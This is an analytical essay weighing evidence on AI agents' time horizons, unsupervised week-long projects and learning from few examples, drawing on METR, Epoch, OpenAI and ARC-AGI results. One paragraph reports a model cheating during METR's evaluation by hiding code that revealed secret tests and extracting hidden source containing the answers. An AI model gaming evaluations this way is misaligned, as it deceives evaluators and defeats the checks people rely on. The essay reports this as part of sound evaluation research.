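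The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. One possible reason is that human testers spend much of a short task on things that have little to do with how hard the problem is. METR watched recordings of its testers and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. The flat stretch matters most for the climb from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that climb crossed it. Today's best models are far beyond it, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

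Another criticism is that METR treats each human completion time as exactly known, even though a typical task had only about four human attempts and 29% of the times in the 228-task suite are values supplied by experts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.5's horizon anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours 15 minutes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

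The doubling time is steadier because it depends only on the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. If every human time is wrong by the same factor $c$, every horizon is too, which adds $\ln c$ to each point and moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error differs between short tasks and long ones.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest, so most had a reason to go slowly. He suspects that real specialists would reduce the times for long tasks far more than for short ones, which would mean progress is slower than the chart shows. Other errors may have the opposite effect. METR averages only successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28%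 to 47%. If METR also gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR, so the slope is less certain than the small variations suggest.

Witkin's other objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, no other people are involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and on the messier half no model tested at that time had a success rate above 30%. However, performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the task families in METR's main source of tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

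When contractors attempted a small set of code changes that METR's engineers had already made, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers, who knew the code. At that rate, a contractor's week of work would take an experienced staff member two to eight hours. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted, so contractors are a reasonable basis for judging an agent that is new to a project, but a poor one for deciding whether it can replace the person who wrote the code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, an even larger gap.

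### Projects beyond the measured horizons

Agents have also carried out some projects far longer than their measured horizons. Cotra reports that by March 2026 they had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run), and had ported a very large game. Each would have taken a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected.

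None of these projects measures a time horizon, and a project's size is a poor guide to the length of the task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand workers could do them at the same time, and parts of a large program can be split up in much the same way. The hard part is making the pieces work together. Still, these projects make it hard to maintain that AI can do none of the software jobs that would take a person weeks.

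The projects all have unusually exact specifications. In a port, the old program defines what the new one should do, and an agent can run both on the same input and compare the outputs.

### What a fast check does for an agent

The calculation about 100 steps doesn't hold when an agent can find its errors and try again. If a job has 20 stages and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job correctly only 12% of the time without checks. If a test after each stage reveals any failure and the agent can try up to three times, each stage succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$. The whole job then succeeds 98% of the time, even though the model is no better at any single attempt.

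Real failures aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every run of about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more retries would not have helped with those. But agents have become better at using feedback. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and found that in 12 of them the agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work. For the newer model o1, this caused only two of 32 failures. Giving up too early had become the most common cause, with 16, though o1's failures were on harder tasks. Both models still struggled when they got no clear feedback.

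Checks also matter during training, because reinforcement learning can use tests and proof checkers to score huge numbers of attempts automatically. As Newsroom America notes, this is why training has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, and why it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. METR also depends on automatic scoring, because measuring one model takes about a thousand runs. Its original suite could therefore contain only the kind of task that models are best placed to learn.

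A check is useful only if the agent can't get around it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating, because a model that finds the answer to an eight-hour problem this way has not done eight hours of work. METR uses software to flag possible cheating and has several people review the flagged runs.

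Much skilled work has no such check. An agent asked to design a useful experiment, for example, gets no error message when its idea is dull. In METR's November update, models were still weaker on tasks that require judgment than on code.

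## Week-long open-ended projects without supervision

As of December 2026, no AI system working unsupervised reliably produces an acceptable result on a loosely specified project that would take a skilled person a week. Agents get through long coding jobs because tests keep revealing their mistakes, but most week-long projects have no such tests. People who grade AI work on open-ended projects still reject most of it, though the share they accept is rising fast.

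### Whose week, and how loose a brief

A "week" here means about 40 hours of a competent person's time, as in METR's time horizons, not 40 hours of agent runtime. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. That is more than a working week of runtime, but most researchers ran several agents in parallel, so the average isn't evidence that any one agent finished a week-long project.

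"Loosely specified" means the client describes a goal in about a page, as they would to a contractor, and the agent has to work out what a good result looks like. This excludes ports of old programs, however large, because their specifications are exact. An "acceptable" result is one the client would use without redoing it.

Much of what the labs call automation still involves human supervision, so it falls outside this claim. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Anthropic's figures come nearer to contradicting the claim. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development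 work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, but a human still supervises. The Rundown AI notes that the index behind this estimate relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

### Judgment tasks at METR

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. This is a good small example of open-ended work, because a design that looks sensible may turn out to measure nothing when someone runs it.

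Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These can both be true if the bar marks a respectable attempt rather than an evaluation METR would run. Faisal takes it that way, writing that the staff judged no design good enough to use. On this reading, "useless" is too harsh for the best designs, even though METR could not use them.

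In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. The task is relevant to week-long projects because an agent with nobody to consult has to judge its own reasoning throughout. The result is weaker evidence than the evaluation designs, though, because careful people also disagree about which philosophical arguments are good.

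METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. METR's results are therefore better evidence of how capable the models are than of how fast they are improving.

METR's tests of individual models support the same verdict. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated. METR still thought it was probably unable to automate frontier research projects of several weeks fully and reliably. By November METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely. (Anthropic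 had the chance to edit METR's November summary before METR approved the final text.)

### Work graded by the people who need it

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested how well AI models could do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

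That does not mean the models could do 65% of the job. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%, and Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The items the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

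Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt and the institute now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks makes sense for studying what remains, but it means the remaining tasks will always look unsolved. In an earlier trial, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. A fairer summary is that AI has gone from doing none of Epoch's tasks to doing at least one. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since October, so the 65% may already be out of date.

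The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D modelling, animation, audio and data analysis. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's deliverable at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The best agent at the index's launch scored 2.5%.

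Some of that sixfold rise may come from the newer models' better scaffolds. The current best score is probably higher than 15.8%, since Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 twice. But an agent that scores 15.8% fails more than four projects in five, which is far from reliable.

The index tests vision as well as open-ended work, because many of its projects depend on seeing. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon for visual computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. An agent that cannot see that its staircase runs into a wall will fail an architecture project even if the brief is exact. Better vision could therefore raise the score considerably even if agents got no better at handling vague goals.

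### Delegated tasks at OpenAI and Google

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them, in a second post titled *Research acceleration*. The Rundown AI reports that from March to October, the rate at which agents succeeded without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

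These tasks are much shorter than a week, but the logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons gives a rough idea of what they imply for longer ones. Place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and draw the curve through both points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks (OpenAI) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks (OpenAI) | 13% | 35% |
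| 50% horizon, from the curve | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| 80% horizon, from the curve | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |
| Success on a 40-hour task, from the curve | 2% | 13% |

The 13% estimate for a week-long task is uncertain. A curve with two free parameters can fit any two points, so the fit doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape, and 40 hours is far outside the data. The estimate may also be too high, since researchers presumably give agents tasks they think the agents can do, and few of those are as open-ended as the projects in the claimed limit. Even a 13% success rate would be far from reliable.

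The Rundown AI mentions two possible explanations for the rise since March: better models and a change in what researchers delegated. The second could matter a lot, because success depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a trained model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of training-run checks went from one fifth to two fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no change in the models. But OpenAI wrote in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, and if researchers give better agents harder work, the raw success rate understates the improvement.

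Researchers value the agents despite these failure rates. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This makes sense if checking an agent's work is much faster than doing the task. If an agent succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks and a researcher needs 20 minutes to check each result, delegating first and redoing the failures takes just under two hours per task on average. That saves about a third of the time, but only if a person catches the 54% of attempts that fail.

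Google has begun to publish similar data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used it to estimate how long a task can be before agents at Google fall below 80% success. According to Faisal, Naam's estimate is about nine minutes, compared with 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment.

### Naam's gap and the replies to it

Naam argues that the best-known forecasts of AI progress rest on benchmarks that are poor guides to real work. Some forecasters estimate a new model's time horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, instead of waiting for METR to measure it. Naam compared such estimates with OpenAI's and Google's own data for the same models. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the observed ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, where the estimate was about six hours and the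 observed horizon was nine minutes. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid progress to superintelligence, overestimates the horizons by factors of 111 and 114.

He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. He blames automatic scoring, which favours well-defined tasks over messy real work. METR largely agrees about the cause. It describes its tasks on its time-horizon page as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and expects horizons across such work to span several orders of magnitude.

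One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The objection has some merit, since converting one benchmark to another adds errors. His method put the frontier horizon for September at 26.7 hours, well past the 16 hours up to which METR trusted its own suite. But the forecasters he criticises take the same risk, so the objection applies to their numbers at least as much as to his.

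Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that estimate concerns clearly defined tasks, which Naam considers unrepresentative. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

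The objection about impossible tasks deserves the most attention, because even a small share of impossible requests greatly lowers an 80% horizon. METR's tasks include almost no impossible ones, since people have usually completed them, but office requests aren't screened this way. Suppose that on possible tasks an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as it roughly is on METR's suite, and that 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed on $0.80/0.85$, or 94%, of the possible ones. On METR's curve, it does so only on tasks at most a twenty-fifth as long as its 50% horizon, so the measured 80% horizon falls fivefold. If 19% of requests are impossible, it falls about 32-fold, which is nearly the whole gap that Naam found at OpenAI. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length.

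That many hopeless requests would be surprising, since researchers choose what to delegate. But OpenAI's data is compatible with such a ceiling. On the rough curves above, the 50% horizon nearly tripled between March and October while the 80% horizon hardly changed. So the growth Naam reports may look slow partly because it is measured at the 80% threshold rather than at 50%.

METR's times come from contractors new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers. If OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, who know their projects well, that difference alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold.

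These replies could therefore explain most of Naam's factor, but they do less to defend the forecasts he is criticising. Naam is right that predicting when agents will do researchers' jobs requires knowing their success rate on the requests researchers actually make, including those that lack context and those that were bad ideas.

### How the projects go wrong

An agent can take a long project in the wrong direction at the start by misunderstanding what the client wants. In METR's tests, Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A supervisor would notice such mistakes in the first progress meeting, but an unsupervised agent can spend the rest of the week working carefully on the wrong question.

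Agents also misread their own results. When Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, the agent set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The bad setting was a minor mistake compared with the misinterpretation, and an experienced researcher would have been suspicious of so many blank answers. A full study based on that pilot would have repeated the mistake. Retries can't fix this kind of error, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

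Other errors are hard even for specialists to notice. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. By the next day it had withdrawn three of the manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Such errors are easier to catch in mathematics, because a proof checker would have rejected the faulty argument and OpenAI had formal versions of many of the proofs. There is no proof checker for a market study or a policy analysis, so a wrong sign in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed until someone acts on the conclusion.

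METR tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects and found that they often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it was. The code lacked tests, ignored the project's formatting or was poorly written. These faults matter more in a long project, where the agent has to build on its own work. Each shortcut makes the next change harder, and after several days the agent may be spending most of its effort on problems it created. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, but researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November post still complained of "AI slop".

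Incomplete work is also common. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' post, when the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, 45.6% of failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. Agents could avoid many of the incomplete or malformed deliverables by opening their own files before handing them in, so these failures may be among the first to disappear. Failures of taste may take longer to fix. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style, Fable 5.1 put so much information into the chart that it no longer communicated effectively, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

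People make all these mistakes as well. But an employee usually shows a draft to a colleague, remembers what the client disliked last time and asks when something looks odd. Current agents have trouble carrying such lessons from one project to the next. The researchers at OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgment in particular. They said the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, although Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

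### A test that would overturn the claim

Fifty projects would be enough to test week-long unsupervised work, if they came from organisations that want the work done. Ten could come from each of five fields, such as research studies, new software with no existing version to copy, data analysis, business planning and design. Each project should take a skilled professional at least 40 hours, which the test's organisers should confirm by paying professionals to do the projects. The briefs should be new and private so that developers can't train on them, and no longer than those a client would send a contractor.

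The agent would get the brief, a computer, internet access and any files a contractor would get. It could ask the client questions before starting and get answers. After that, nobody could comment on a draft, restart a stalled run, fix a broken tool or choose the best of several attempts. The developer would have to choose one scaffold in advance and use it for every project. Spending on computing should not be limited, since the claim is about what agents can do and not about what is economical, but the developer should publish the total.

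People who normally accept or reject such work would judge the results without knowing whether an agent or a professional produced them. Two judges would decide whether they would use each deliverable with no more than minor edits, and a third would settle disagreements. A rubric score can't replace that judgment, as Epoch's 65% shows. A specialist should then spend a day or two on each accepted deliverable, rerunning the analysis or trying to extend the code, because the worst errors in this kind of work are those a reader doesn't notice.

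The claim would be refuted if the judges accepted at least 40 of the 50 agent deliverables and the specialists upheld those acceptances. With 40 successes, the true success rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%, a fair meaning of "reliably" for work this difficult. If the judges accepted fewer than 80% of the professionals' deliverables, the threshold should drop to that rate, because an agent should not be held to a higher standard than the person it would replace.

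An agent might also pass in one field and fail in the others. Ten projects per field would be too few to show that, but a follow-up with fifty projects in the promising field could. If agents passed the follow-up, the verdict would change from "standing" to "narrowed". Software is the most likely field for this to happen first, because an agent can write its own tests for at least part of what the client wants.

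## Learning a new task from few examples

A professional who takes on an unfamiliar project can usually learn what it requires from a few examples and some trial and error. Critics have long said that neural networks can't do this because they need enormous amounts of data. That is still true of training a network from scratch, but a trained model can now learn some new tasks very quickly. In September 2026, one such model worked out dozens of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people took. The claim is now limited to longer and more complicated tasks, and to the amount of data a model is trained on before it is given the new task.

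### Letters and ice floes

Before Marcus complained that deep learning is "data hungry", *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) had made the point more fully. It compared people with neural networks on two tasks, one of which was recognising handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. After seeing a single example of a character, people asked to find it among 20 characters in someone else's handwriting chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, and a deep network 13.5%. A program that Lake had designed to represent characters as pen strokes got 3.3% wrong, so a machine could learn from one example if its designer built in the right assumptions.

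The other task was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. After about 924 hours of play, a network from DeepMind scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions did far better, but they needed a similar amount of play. Lake and colleagues added that a person who knows the game can switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have to train again.

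The Frostbite network started from random weights and learned only from the screen and the score, while the tester already knew about ice, water and ladders. A language model also starts a new task with a great deal of knowledge, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much difference this makes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues told the model that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote one about an excited little sister. Marcus had used *schmister* to illustrate this kind of learning from a definition.

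Chollet explains such successes differently. In *Deep Learning with Python* he argues that a language model has memorised millions of small text-processing programs and that a prompt merely retrieves one of them. On this view, when GPT-3 used a new word, it was mostly reusing a pattern from thousands of dictionaries. He says a model would be "helpless" when faced with something that has no direct equivalent in its training data. Testing this requires tasks that training can't have covered, and Chollet had already built a set of them.

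### Skill per unit of experience

François Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Skill alone is a poor measure because a developer can increase it by giving the system more practice. If two players reach the same chess rating, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided that neither began with more relevant knowledge.

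A fair test of learning from few examples must control for prior knowledge. The puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) need only ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one grid before a change and one after. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

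One of the public puzzles has green lines on a black background, and some of the black cells turn yellow. The rule that fits every example is to colour any black area from which one can't reach the edge of the grid without crossing green, moving only up, down, left and right. Most people see this as "fill in the closed shapes" within seconds. In the smallest example, a six-by-six grid, the two cells that turn yellow each have a green cell directly above, below, left and right, so a solver might guess that any black cell with four green neighbours turns yellow. A larger example rules this out, because whole blocks of black cells turn yellow, including cells with no green neighbour. Shapes with a gap in their outline stay black inside. Reading about other puzzles might supply the idea of filling a shape, but not the answer to this one.

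### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained unsolved for five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. According to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although the models had grown enormously in between.

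Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". The difference was that o3 reasoned at length before it answered. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer immediately still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so Chollet's retrieval argument describes those models reasonably well, but not models that can try out a rule, find that it fails and try another.

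ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% at $30 a puzzle. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

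High scores on these two sets are weaker evidence of fast learning than they appear. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, which leaves the model little to work out during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.

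### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make this kind of preparation harder. It consists of short games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer, and must find out by experiment, without instructions, what each one does and how to win. Later levels combine mechanisms from earlier ones. Most of the 135 games are private, and the foundation designed those to differ from the 25 public ones.

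The score counts moves. On each level, the foundation compares the model's number of moves $a$ with a human baseline $h$, and gives a score of

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level. One that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs 100 moves where people need 10 would get 1%. Test runs stop at five times the baseline, where a level would be worth 4%. Later levels weigh more, and an unfinished level scores zero, so a model that matches the baseline on the first four of five levels but doesn't finish the last gets two thirds of the marks for that game.

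Only moves in the game affect the score, so a model can reason for an hour between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs, not how much computation it uses. That is a fair reading of Chollet's definition, though it favours a machine that can think for longer than a volunteer would.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The human baseline is the median number of moves among those who finished the level, so it is stricter than the average person's performance. A game qualified for the set if at least two of the ten completed it. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A model that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player.

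At launch the best model scored 0.5%. In spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
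| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the standard-scaffold figures for the last three models. ARC Prize's fuller analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

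### Does remembering count as help?

The two columns differ a great deal because the standard scaffold deletes the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model chose to write down. OpenAI objected to this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with settings that kept its reasoning from move to move and compressed older material when space ran out. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard.

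Neither setting contains anything about ARC. Chollet accepted their use, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that settings available to every customer and "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" are fair. He was right, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a test that wipes a model's reasoning after each move does not compare the two fairly. The standard scaffold is still useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions.

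Models can score much higher on ARC-AGI-3 games with scaffolds written for those games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reported 99% on the public games in July, when the best verified score on private games was still under 8%. Such a result partly reflects the skill of the people who designed the procedure, and it may not carry over to other games. The ARC Prize Foundation found that a scaffold built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

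GPT-6 Astra had no such help, so its September result refutes the claim that no AI system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. Some doubt remains because outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of invented games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, as developers may have done with the earlier puzzles. Using private games with different mechanisms reduces the benefit of such training but doesn't eliminate it. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, compared with about $18 per completed game for a human tester, but the higher cost isn't a serious objection to the result.

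ARC Prize also points out that the games are small, closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Most real tasks have none of these properties. A player's learning also ends with the game. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether skills on such puzzles last.

### Longer games

AI models can now finish Pokémon games, which take tens of hours. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only a generic scaffold. On 13 August, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that this had already happened. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours.

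Cotra argues that the fairest comparison is between the computation each player uses, and that by this measure the model learned more efficiently than a child. She estimates that a child's brain performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second and that a leading model uses roughly $4 \times 10^{11}$ per token. Fifty hours of a child's thinking is then $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens, or 2,500 a second over the same fifty hours. A single copy of a model playing a game writes far fewer. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a hundred or more. The model has also probably read the many Pokémon walkthroughs on the web, which most ten-year-olds haven't.

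For her harder forecast, Cotra therefore chose Slay the Spire 2, a card-based strategy game so new that little advice about it existed. She gave a 20% chance that an AI without guides or special training would win as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. As of August, no AI had done so. One project with a scaffold built for the game had won six of ten attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 attempts two levels higher. Progress was fast, but models were still far from mastery later in the year, when Epoch AI reported that leading models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, across the original game and its sequel.

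Epoch's other test measures learning directly. It uses part of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game in which players build decks of cards and explore a wilderness. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play this part and may need dozens of attempts to master it. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that models did not improve over 30 plays and scored far below experts.

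Epoch AI now reports that GPT-6 Astra scores above the median human player on average and occasionally matches the best. At first, Astra got perfect scores on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. Finding such a card is a real achievement, and keen players look for them too, but it is weaker evidence that the model learns from practice. A model that spots the best card by reading the rules carefully on its first attempt may have nothing left to learn from the next 29, and a high average doesn't show whether later games went better than earlier ones.

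### The data that came before

Before it plays any game, a language model has trained on far more text than a person ever encounters. BabyLM, a competition for training language models on child-sized data, allows up to 100 million words, roughly its organisers' estimate of what a child hears by about age 13. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, over 2,000 times that limit. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion, over 100,000 times the limit. Reading that much without a break would take a person more than 80,000 years, far longer than the 924 hours of Frostbite.

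A common reply is that newborns start with brains shaped by half a billion years of evolution, and that pretraining does a similar job for a model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called pretraining a crude version of evolution. On this view, a fair comparison starts when the person and the model first see the new task. By that standard, Astra learns as quickly as people do, at least in small games.

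The comparison between pretraining and evolution works only in part. The human genome holds about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution could therefore have passed on a good way of learning and some useful expectations, but not the large store of facts that pretraining also supplies. ARC's designers tried to make those facts useless by leaving out words and cultural symbols. They succeeded, which makes ARC-AGI-3 a better comparison of humans and models than Pokémon.

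People also learn from experience other than text. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model, so children also use a lot of data if sight counts. The number of bytes can't be what matters most, though, because what the eyes see changes little from one moment to the next, and children born blind learn to speak and reason well.

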